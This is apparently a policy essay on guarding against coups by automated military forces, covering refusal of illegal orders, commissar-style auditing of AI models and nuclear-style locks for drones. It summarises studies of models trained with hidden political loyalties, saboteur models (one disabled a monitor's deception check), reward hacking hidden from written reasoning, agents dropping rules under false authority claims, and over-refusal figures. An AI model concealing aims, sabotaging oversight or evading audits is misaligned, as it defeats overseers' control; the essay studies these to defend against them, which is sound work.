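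A disputed succession would be the hardest test for automated forces. After Côte d'Ivoire's presidential election in 2010, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner. The Constitutional Council, the country's highest constitutional body, was led by an ally of President Laurent Gbagbo. It cancelled votes in the north and declared Gbagbo the winner. The United Nations recognised Ouattara. Software that followed the Constitutional Council would have fought for Gbagbo. He kept power until his capture in April 2011, after a conflict that killed about 3,000 people.

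The machines could instead do nothing until the dispute over who is president ended, but that would favour whichever side had more armed men. It might work better to set a rule in advance, such as requiring parliament and the courts to agree on who the president is before the force accepts new orders. A would-be dictator would then have to gain control of both institutions, which takes longer than seizing a palace.

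Some rulers have time to change what the law allows. In May 2021 El Salvador's legislature, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, replaced the judges of the constitutional court. That September the new judges ruled that he could run for immediate re-election, which earlier rulings had forbidden. An automated force built to follow the law would have had no unlawful order to refuse.

Models may already be too willing to side with whoever makes the rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refused 75.4 per cent of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse the same political request when it concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even for peaceful rallies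 supporting the government. Such refusals would hinder an uprising but would not restrain the ruler.

Laws written for people may also work badly for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software, and that an action that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when AI does it faster and at larger scale.

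### Would refusal weaken civilian command?

Critics reply that a machine that can refuse orders gives power to the people who trained it. In the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and the White House's June 2026 memorandum also stresses the chain of command. A mistaken refusal could get soldiers killed. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, who work for a company that builds military AI, want models never to refuse soldiers' legitimate questions (*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, 2026).

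Soldiers already have a duty to refuse some orders, and most people do not think this undermines civilian control. But if one soldier wrongly refuses, the rest of the unit can carry on, whereas a flaw in shared software could stop every machine during a battle.

The objection is therefore strongest against broad rules that would have software judge every strike, and much weaker against a short list of forbidden acts, such as using force against parliament, the courts or election officials. An elected government seldom has a lawful reason to order such acts, so it would lose little if its forces could not carry them out. Lawmakers could write the list, which would also answer the complaint that companies are making policy.

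### Do current models refuse?

Models refuse obvious requests more often than disguised ones. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in which governments or companies tried to gain undue control. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with about half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. But when asked for small changes to software that clearly served an authoritarian purpose, all five complied almost every time. One model fixed a fault in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose.

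Newer models may do better. *The Alignment Tax*, from the blog Live in the Future, reports results from what appears to be an extended version of the test. Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 attempts that built up through a series of coding requests, while GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, resisted one of 21. The blog is little known, so its results are weaker evidence than Hall's, but they suggest that developers can train models to notice context.

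*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help in taking power from someone else. On average the models refused 23.6 per cent of these requests, rising from 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. The requests did not specify any illegal method, so many of the answers may have been reasonable. Each test also used a single message, with the model's reasoning switched off. Swapping the countries of the two sides sometimes changed whether a model refused the same request, which is more worrying for a disputed succession, although the average differences were small.

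Tests based on military law give mixed results. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which most of the eight models tested refused over 90 per cent of 322 requests to violate the laws of war. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions drawn from American rules on war and military ethics, and found that their performance varied substantially. Counting refusals is not enough to judge whether a model acts lawfully, because *WARBENCH* (2026) found that how often a model refused military requests did not predict how lawfully it acted when it accepted them.

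AI agents are particularly vulnerable to claims of authority. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents largely stopped following rules when a manager claimed to have authorised an exemption. Someone attempting a self-coup would make the same kind of claim, and might hold an office that makes it credible. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* found that telling agents to obey the law helped, but not enough to make them do so reliably.

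None of these experiments involved ordering a model in charge of armed machines to seize a parliament. Tests of public models also don't show how military versions would behave. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. But according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the company has said that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Legislators who wanted to rely on refusal as a safeguard would need someone to test the versions the army uses, and to retest them after every update.

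## Can the political commissar be a model for auditing AI forces?

If lawmakers want machines that refuse illegal orders, someone has to check that the models an army uses would do so. Communist governments faced a similar problem with officers, and placed a party official, the political commissar, beside each commander. An auditor of an AI force could usefully copy the commissar's access and veto power. But auditors today find a hidden loyalty in a model only some of the time. A commissar also protects whoever appointed him, which is little help if that person is planning a self-coup.

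### Two signatures on an order

Revolutionary France sent political representatives to its armies in the 1790s, but the Red Army turned the idea into a system. In 1918 Leon Trotsky, who ran the new army, needed experienced officers, and most of them had served the tsar. By 1920 he had recruited nearly 50,000 of these former tsarist officers. A commissar worked beside the commander and signed his orders to vouch that they had no counter-revolutionary purpose. Trotsky let commissars delay an order only if they had good grounds to suspect treason. If they merely thought it unwise, they had to let it go ahead and complain to their superiors.

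Commissars reported through their own chain to a political administration that worked as a department of the party's Central Committee. They relied on party cells, small groups of party members inside each unit, to learn what soldiers and officers were saying.

Dual command made decisions slower and blurred responsibility for them, and Soviet leaders kept changing their minds about whether it was worth the cost.

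| Date | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 1918 | Dual command | The army depended on former tsarist officers |
| From March 1925 | Gradual move to single command | More commanders were party members whom the new state had trained |
| May 1937 | Dual command | Stalin distrusted the high command and was about to purge it |
| August 1940 | Single command | The army had fought badly against Finland |
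| July 1941 | Dual command | Germany had invaded and whole armies were collapsing |
| October 1942 | Single command | Commanders had shown their loyalty, and the army needed quicker decisions |

Stalin brought commissars back when he trusted his officers least and dropped them when he most needed the army to fight well, much as Talmadge's work on coup-proofing would predict. After 1942 the political officer became the commander's deputy, who still ran political education and reported to the party but could no longer veto an order.

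### Did commissars control officers or join them?

Roman Kolkowicz, in *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967), described a lasting conflict between officers who wanted professional independence and a party that used political officers to deny it to them. But Timothy Colton, in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), looked at what political officers did from day to day and found that they mostly helped their commanders. A commander and his political officer were both responsible for their unit's training, discipline and morale, so a political officer who reported a scandal damaged his own record too. Colton thought the army stayed obedient largely because the party gave it most of what it wanted.

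Colton's account seems to fit ordinary units better, and Kolkowicz's to fit crises at the top. In October 1957 the head of the army's political administration, Aleksei Zheltov, complained to the party leadership that the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, was curbing political work in the army. The leadership dismissed Zhukov within days. The separate reporting line worked that time, though Nikita Khrushchev already had his own reasons to want Zhukov gone.

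Stalin did not trust the commissars either. Yan Gamarnik, who headed the army's political administration, killed himself in 1937 to avoid arrest, and the secret police arrested his successor, Pyotr Smirnov, the following year. The secret police also kept their own informers in the army, which makes it hard to say how much commissars contributed to preventing coups. The leaders of the attempted coup in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the successor to Stalin's secret police.

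### China keeps both officers

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) still pairs each commander with a political officer of equal rank, from company level up. In larger units, a party committee that includes both officers makes the important decisions collectively, and the political commissar is usually its secretary. In an emergency, the commander can act first and explain to the committee afterwards. The system has not ensured that political officers are themselves reliable. In October 2025, the party expelled Admiral Miao Hua, who had run the department in charge of them.

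Chinese military writers want people to keep control of AI. Around the start of 2025, an article in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, argued that AI should support commanders without replacing them, and that people should make the plans and machines should carry them out. In July 2025, three writers warned in the same newspaper that humanoid combat robots could kill indiscriminately, and called for more research on the law and ethics of using them.

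Keeping a human in control of automated forces does not guarantee that the party stays in control, because that human could be a disloyal general. In June 2024, Xi Jinping told the army's political officers that its guns must always be in the hands of people loyal to the party. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 national plan call for both faster development of "intelligent" forces and stricter political loyalty. They do not specify how a party committee would check a model's training, and political officers would need very different skills to do it.

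Committees also decide slowly, while much of the appeal of AI is speed. The most likely solution is for the committee to approve the limits on an attack before launch and leave the strikes to the machines, in which case the commissar would supervise settings more than orders.

### What an auditor could copy

Four features of the commissar system could carry over to auditing an AI force.

| Feature | In the Red Army | In an AI force |
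|---|---|---|
| Independent reporting line | Commissars answered to the party, outside the military chain | Auditors answer to a body outside both the military command and the supplier |
| Access to everything | Commissars saw orders, and party cells reported from inside units | Auditors see the model's weights, training data, training code and records of orders |
| Power to block | An order needed the commissar's signature | No new software version runs without the auditors' signature |
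| Resistance to capture | Weak, since commissars shared the commander's successes and failures | Auditors' pay and promotion do not depend on the force performing well |

The power to block would disrupt operations less with software than it did with orders, because auditors could approve a version before anyone installs it, whereas Soviet commanders needed a second signature in the middle of a battle. Trotsky's narrow rule would also suit auditors, who could block a version on evidence of a hidden loyalty or a missing safety limit, but only report one that they think performs badly. If they could also block versions for poor performance, they could hold up urgent fixes and would come to share the blame for the army's failures.

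Approving software does not cover what commanders later do with it, so auditors would need the records of orders as well.

Auditors of AI forces may resist capture more easily than commissars in one respect, since a model cannot befriend them or offer them a promotion, but the model's makers can. AI models also do much of the auditing in recent experiments, so a developer who secretly controlled the auditing model could make it overlook the loyalty it was meant to detect.

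### Searching models for hidden aims

Access to the training data mattered a great deal in the best-known test of auditors (Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known mistakes in the program that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. Other teams, who were not told the aim, tried to find it by questioning the model, examining its internal workings and studying its training data. Three of the four teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed had no access to the data (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). An AI investigator later uncovered a hidden goal in the same challenge, partly by noticing that the model recommended bottled water too often (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025).

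Because one planted aim in one model is a small sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They trained the models to deny these behaviours, then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

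The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied opening passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse than the best tool, and one made the agent less successful than it was with no tool. On the models whose training hid the behaviour best, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent.

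An audit with a 22 per cent chance of success would do little to deter a small plot. In the earlier example, it would reduce the five conspirators' chance of keeping their secret from 90 per cent to about 70 per cent. Five such audits would find the behaviour at least once 71 per cent of the time if their failures were unrelated, but auditors who use the same methods tend to miss the same things. The 22 per cent figure is also generous because it counts ten guesses as one attempt, and an army would have to work out which of the ten suspicions was true.

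These figures may be too low or too high for today's models. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and today's best models would probably investigate better. But they could also hide an aim better, and the planted behaviours came from brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that developers built in from the start.

### A loyalty to one politician

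Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, came closest to testing the danger that matters for coups. They trained three sizes of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, to favour one politician. The model encouraged users towards violence or sabotage if they already held extreme views and acting on those views would help that politician. It behaved normally with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of those where the user's views would have helped a different politician.

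Auditors who could only converse with the models or feed them text almost always missed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed techniques, 30 times each on every model, and none detected anything unless the auditor knew which politician the model was loyal to. Even then, no technique succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time. Knowing only the kind of conversation that triggered the loyalty did not help. The samples were small, so a technique that failed in all 30 tries could still have a true success rate of up to about one in ten.

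An army's auditors would have an advantage, because few people could plausibly gain from a secretly loyal force: the head of state, some ministers and generals, the heads of the suppliers and a handful of foreign governments. The auditors could test for loyalty to each in turn. Running 20 automated audits for each pairing of 20 suspects with 50 possible triggers would take 20,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list, but a defence ministry might well pay for it. The search would still fail if the real trigger were not on the list.

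Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model 100 random samples at a time from mixtures of ordinary and planted conversations, and asked it to rate how worrying each sample was. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. Finding even one is enough to start an investigation. But other researchers have passed traits from one model to another through data that looks harmless, so a skilled plotter might get past this check too.

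For this reason, Forethought recommends examining a model's training data and training code as well as the model itself. An army that buys a finished model seldom receives the data or code, and would have to demand them in the contract.

### Why someone has to read the transcripts

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditors on an easier case in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were the saboteurs had two hours to study the results.

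The researcher identified all five correctly. Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one saboteur. It had rated most of the individual acts of sabotage correctly, but lost the evidence when it averaged thousands of conversations into a summary. One model, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had made the monitor stop looking for deception. The researcher found such cases by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

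Auditors of an army could make the same mistake if they relied on summaries. A model that behaves well in 1,999 conversations and badly in the one about a disputed election would still score well on average.

Auditors also need a standard to judge against. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a model with similar models, but acknowledges that the verdict depends on which ones the auditor chooses. That could work for chatbots, but an army may have few comparable models, and if one supplier trained them all, they might share a fault.

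### Can auditors trust a model's written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be the best evidence an auditor has. One of Treutlein's saboteurs refused an improper request, but its reasoning stated that its hidden goal was sabotage and wondered whether it was being tested. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have approved. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that an AI monitor caught cheating on programming tasks far better when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, even if the monitor was weaker than the model it was checking.

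But training can make the reasoning less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for cheating also affected the model's written reasoning. The results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), show that words associated with cheating became 61 per cent rarer during training, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

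Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, and that the signs of cheating in its solutions track the true number. An auditor reading its reasoning would have seen 89 of those cases. At the end there would have been 126 cases, but the auditor would have seen only 80 and concluded that cheating was declining.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to stop. Saddam Hussein's officers learned to leave defeats out of their reports because honesty was dangerous, and a training penalty can lead a model to make similar omissions without fear.

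A training penalty can make a model's reasoning misleading even if it isn't aimed at cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) describes a model trained with a common penalty that stops it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not yet exist.

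Auditors should therefore treat incriminating reasoning as strong evidence and clean reasoning as weak evidence. They would also need to know whether anyone had penalised the reasoning during training, which is another reason to demand the training records. As with legal checks, this evidence would come mainly from command systems, not small drones.

### Who appoints the auditor?

AI companies currently arrange most of the outside scrutiny of their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models sabotaging its work was very low but not fully negligible. A separate team inside the company reviewed the report, and so did METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, internal documents and interviews with key employees. This access was substantial,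 but it depended on Anthropic's consent, whereas a commissar did not need the commander's.

Communist parties appointed commissars to protect the party, even where that meant using the army against the public. Under China's constitution, the armed forces belong to the people, but the party claims absolute leadership over them. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and the 38th took part in the killings that June. A military court later sent Xu to prison. A ruler who appointed the auditors of an automated force could likewise use them to find and remove any tendency in its AI systems to refuse orders.

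Democracies have tried other ways of appointing someone to monitor the military. Germany's parliament elects a commissioner for the armed forces, who can demand files, visit any unit without warning and hear complaints directly from soldiers. The commissioner reports independently but cannot block an order. In the United States, the president can remove the Pentagon's inspector general. President Trump did so in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

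A commissioner like Germany's, but with the power to refuse a software version, would come close to what an automated force needs. Forethought also recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Without expertise in the legislature, a parliament's auditor would depend on the army's engineers. Legislators from the ruler's party might still choose a compliant auditor, so requiring the opposition's consent to the appointment would be safer.

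Even an independent auditor can only find what someone has hidden. If a head of state openly orders an AI force built to put presidential commands above the law, the auditors will confirm that the software works as ordered. Only a law forbidding such a design would give them grounds to refuse approval.

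## Could the locks on nuclear weapons be a model for autonomous ones?

Auditors can check that an autonomous weapon's software works as intended, but the army must also keep the wrong people from using it. Nuclear-armed states have long faced this problem. The United States fits many of its nuclear weapons with a permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming the weapon without a code held by higher authority. Similar locks could make it harder for officers or thieves to turn autonomous weapons on the government, especially weapons kept near the capital. But they would be easier to remove than nuclear locks, and they would not restrain a president who controlled the codes.

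### From a lone sentry to a coded lock

By 1960 the United States had nuclear weapons at its NATO allies' bases. Members of Congress toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and found allied aircraft ready to take off with a working American bomb on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. At a German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

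Weapons engineers proposed a lock inside the bomb, and President John F. Kennedy approved it on 6 June 1962 in the White House's National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. The memorandum committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The locks were originally meant more to control weapons in allied countries than to stop rogue American officers.

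American commanders resisted the locks for years. They eventually accepted them, partly because locks let them spread weapons among more bases in a crisis without losing control of them. When Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no lock, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons. Fitting locks to the rest took about two more years.

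A permissive action link interrupts the circuits that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. The earliest were mechanical combination locks with three digits, and later ones had four so that two people could each know half the code. Electronic versions accept six or twelve digits and allow only a limited number of attempts. If the limit were ten, a thief guessing a six-digit code would succeed one time in 100,000. On the more advanced versions, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock will disable the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that this would probably defeat even a thief with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory.

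In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver distinguishes the code that unlocks a weapon from the message that authorises its use. People often confuse the two when they talk about the president's "nuclear codes". As Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), the card the president carries only proves his identity. The Pentagon's command centre then sends launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, with the chosen plan, codes to prove the order is genuine and codes to unlock the missiles. The National Security Agency and Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

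### Always and never

A lock does not stop an insider who has the code, so nuclear forces also use a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together to carry out a sensitive step. In guidance reprinted in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the US standards agency, NIST, advises organisations using such rules to consider rotating the duty, so that partners have less chance to collude, and to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval in an emergency.

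Each squadron of 50 American land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers. A crew votes to launch by carrying out the order. Two votes are enough, so the missiles could still launch if three crews refused. A submarine launch reportedly requires four officers, including the captain.

Feaver calls the problem the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use and never work otherwise. Each extra lock or signature makes misuse less likely but adds another way for a legitimate order to fail. To gauge that risk, Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

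Britain has put more weight on "always". *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), a collection edited by Henry Sokolski and Bruno Tertrais, describes British bombs, in service until 1998, that crews armed with a bicycle lock key. British submarine commanders can still launch without a code from outside, because an enemy might destroy London before anyone could send one.

### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

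Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a nuclear scholar, reported that the unlocking code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977. When Congress asked about the story after press reports in 2013, the Pentagon replied that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

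Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. Under a 1973 manual, crews were to keep the eight code wheels at zero in normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for changing them. A crew member only had to turn a switch to unlock the missiles. By March 1978 a new manual required crews to enter an unlock code. According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, engineers were removing the code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with the launch order.

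These documents support Blair on the main point. The Air Force may have meant that the zeros were a default setting and not a code, but either way the lock could not stop the crews, because what they needed to unlock their missiles was on the panel in front of them.

Strategic Air Command changed the system partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews working more often, so it planned to let one officer sleep during a shift. Blair says crews had already been breaking the two-person rule this way for years. Operators who had to approve drone strikes in pairs every day would probably find shortcuts too, such as sharing passwords.

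### Nuclear weapons in coups and upheavals

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who opposed independence for Algeria seized Algiers, just as France was about to test a nuclear device at Reggan, in the Algerian desert. The coup's leader, Maurice Challe, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. President Charles de Gaulle wanted it exploded quickly. Thiry hesitated for about a day, then detonated it at dawn on 25 April, about four hours after the coup had collapsed. The yield was about a kiloton instead of the expected six or more, probably partly because of hasty preparation and a sandstorm.

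Tertrais concludes in the collection that the device was never really at risk. The rebels would have had to send scarce troops about 1,000 miles to capture it, and they could not have used it as a weapon because it depended on a mechanism in the test tower. De Gaulle apparently brought the test forward mainly to show that he was still in charge. But Thiry had received conflicting orders from Paris and Algiers, and no lock would have stopped him from obeying the rebels.

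China's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, endangered its nuclear programme for much longer. In another chapter, Mark Stokes describes rival factions at the nuclear weapons factory in Qinghai province. In early 1967 the military commander in neighbouring Xinjiang threatened to seize the test base unless Mao Zedong restrained the Red Guards, the young radicals Mao had encouraged. Stokes also suggests that radicalism inspired a dangerous test in October 1966, in which a missile carried a live warhead over populated areas, and that some people saw the test as unauthorised.

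*Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki 2015) disputes this account of the test. In March 1966, before the Cultural Revolution began, Premier Zhou Enlai chaired the meeting that decided to hold the test, and he and Mao later authorised the launch. Officials mainly feared that Red Guards would delay the test by commandeering the train carrying the warhead. Kulacki admits that Chinese histories are open to question, but the only source Stokes cites for the claim also describes a deliberate, authorised test.

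After the unrest, Chinese leaders prepared to move the warheads to a more secure site in the mountains of Shaanxi province. A separate organisation guarded the warheads there, and when Stokes wrote, most were still stored apart from their missiles. This arrangement resembles counterbalancing, since the missile units could not use the warheads without the custodians. An army could likewise store explosives apart from its drones, which would protect the capital even if hackers took over the drones' software.

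In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases that Soviet leaders used to authorise a nuclear launch. The chiefs of the three strategic services decided to cut the plotters off from the nuclear command system. With the briefcases, the plotters could send an order, but they still needed officers to pass it on.

Turkey's attempted coup of 2016 came closest to involving weapons fitted with these locks. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports that about 50 American bombs were in underground vaults at Incirlik Air Base, guarded by American troops. During the coup, a Turkish aircraft from the base refuelled the jets that bombed parliament. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) reports that the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, later asked the Americans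 for asylum. They refused, and Turkish police arrested him. The base lost outside electricity for nearly a week.

Woolf reports that most experts considered the bombs safe. The locks and vaults are designed to delay intruders until troops can respond. Some people speculated that someone with inside help might eventually disable the locks, though nobody is known to have tried.

These cases show that nuclear weapons have survived several upheavals, but not how well a lock would hold against determined plotters. Someone trying to seize a palace has little use for a bomb that would destroy the city around it, except perhaps to bargain with. Armed drones would be far more useful, so their locks would probably face more serious attacks.

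### What could autonomous weapons copy?

In 2025 Forethought recommended that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Coded locks are one way to enforce that rule. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, and cites permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as evidence that governments can credibly lock certain weapons.

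| Control | Nuclear counterpart | In an autonomous weapon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed orders | Codes that prove a launch order is genuine | The weapon rejects orders without a valid signature | Someone may steal the signing key |
| Approval by several officials | Split codes and the two-person rule | A signature is valid only if enough officials contribute | Officials may collude or be out of reach |
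| Expiring authorisation | A launch order for one particular plan | The weapon stops attacking when its permission runs out | Loyal weapons also stop if they lose contact |
| Geographic limits | Sensors that block arming until a warhead has followed a missile's flight | The weapon will not attack in protected areas | False position signals may mislead it |
| Off-switch | Codes that disable a bomb | A signal shuts the weapon down | The signal may not arrive, or plotters may hold the switch |

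In a digital signature system, an official signs an order with a secret key, and the weapon checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone who captures the weapon finds only the public key, which cannot sign new orders. Each order would also need a serial number and an expiry time, because plotters could otherwise record a genuine order and send it again later.

Engineers can divide the secret key among several officials so that no one ever holds all of it. The weapon then accepts an order only if, say, three of five officials have signed. The four-digit nuclear lock that two people opened together was a simple version of the same idea.

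Unlike an off-switch, an expiring authorisation still works when the weapon is out of contact. Suppose plotters capture 100 drones and jamming blocks four-fifths of messages, as in the earlier example. A single shutdown signal would stop about 20 of them. One-hour authorisations would stop all 100 within the hour, but they would also stop loyal drones at the front that could not renew theirs. Authorisations there would have to last longer.

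In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes three tests of whether people have meaningful control over an autonomous weapon, two of which concern time and geography. Cook writes about regulating weapons in general, but limits on when and where a weapon can attack would also limit its use in a coup.

Forethought recommends an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. This could be a separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon's firing mechanism. For a drone in flight, the circuit might also need to trigger a safe landing.

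### How many officials should have to agree?

Suppose five officials each hold part of the key. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal and a 90 per cent chance of being reachable when the government needs an order signed. If these chances are independent, the number of signatures required determines both the risk that disloyal officials could issue an order themselves and the risk that the government could not issue one when it needed to.

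| Signatures required | Chance that enough officials are disloyal to misuse the force | Chance that enough officials are reachable for a legitimate order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% |

Requiring three signatures keeps both risks below 1 per cent. Requiring all five almost eliminates misuse, but legitimate orders would fail about two times in five. The table overstates how often legitimate orders would succeed, because a disloyal official might be reachable but refuse to sign. If each official must be both loyal and reachable, the chance that one will sign is 81 per cent. The government could then get three signatures about 95 per cent of the time, but all five only 35 per cent.

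Fewer officials could be required to stop the force than to use it. But if any one official could stop it, there would be a 41 per cent chance that a disloyal official could shut down the government's defences. Requiring two officials would reduce this to about 8 per cent. A government might accept that risk in peacetime but require three officials during a war.

The weakest assumption is that the officials are independent of one another. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one conspiracy has won over all five, the risk of misuse is at least 5 per cent, even if all five must sign. Officials appointed by the same president from the same faction would be especially likely to act together. A government could reduce this danger by choosing them from different institutions and parties. It should also keep them in different places, so that an attack on the capital could not put them all out of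 reach at once.

Plotters could also force loyal officials to sign. In 2016 Turkey's chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, said plotters had held a gun to his head to make him sign a proclamation, and that he had refused. Designers could give each official a second code that looks valid but raises an alarm, though plotters who knew about it might threaten the official's family.

### Why drones are harder to lock

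Woolf put the number of American nuclear bombs in Europe at around 200 in 2016, whereas Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year. Sending a signed order to a million drones is easy, but protecting a million locks is harder because soldiers lose drones on the battlefield and the enemy can take them apart. If every drone contained the same secret code, a single captured drone could expose the whole fleet. Public keys avoid that problem, but engineers would still have to protect each lock from tampering at a price that makes sense for cheap weapons.

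A thief could get around the lock on a small drone more easily than the lock on a nuclear bomb. Tampering with the bomb can leave it useless until the factory rebuilds it. A small drone's motors, camera and explosive are ordinary parts, so someone with a workshop could replace its control board and fly it again. Replacing each board would take time, so the lock would still hinder plotters who needed hundreds of drones in one night.

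Nuclear forces almost never need to unlock their weapons, but an army at war uses drones every hour. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* points out that American nuclear safeguards mainly prevent use before the president authorises it, and that unauthorised launches become more likely after a first limited strike. An army that had unlocked its drones for a long war would run a similar risk. Officials might sign broad permissions for weeks at a time because they could not review every mission.

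Automated units stationed at home seldom have a lawful reason to fire. An automated guard near a parliament could stay locked for years, as a nuclear missile does, and officials would have time to consider each request to use it. The units most useful to plotters are therefore among the easiest to lock. The guard would still need some way to defend itself against a sudden attack, perhaps by keeping some human soldiers.

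Software is the biggest difference between the two kinds of weapon. A permissive action link physically interrupts a circuit inside the bomb, whereas an ordinary update could remove a check written in software. A two-person rule for changing code would help, but two engineers might still collude.

Designers could instead put the lock in a separate chip that updates cannot alter. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses programmable devices for AI chips that would block forbidden functions. A similar device in a weapon could check signatures, time and location before allowing it to fire. But if nobody can change the chip, nobody can fix its flaws. If officials can change it, doing so should require at least as many signatures as using the weapon.

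### Does a lock stop the person who controls the codes?

American nuclear locks do nothing to stop a president, because they are meant to ensure that only the president can order a strike. The National Security Council adopted this policy in 1948. Lawyers review strike plans in advance and advisers can object, but Knight-Boyle notes that the president can ignore the advice. The people who receive the order check that it came from the president, and no other official has to agree that it is wise. In a poll she cites, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with this arrangement. Blair, quoted in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, warned that no safeguards can reliably prevent "misbehavior at the very apex of government".

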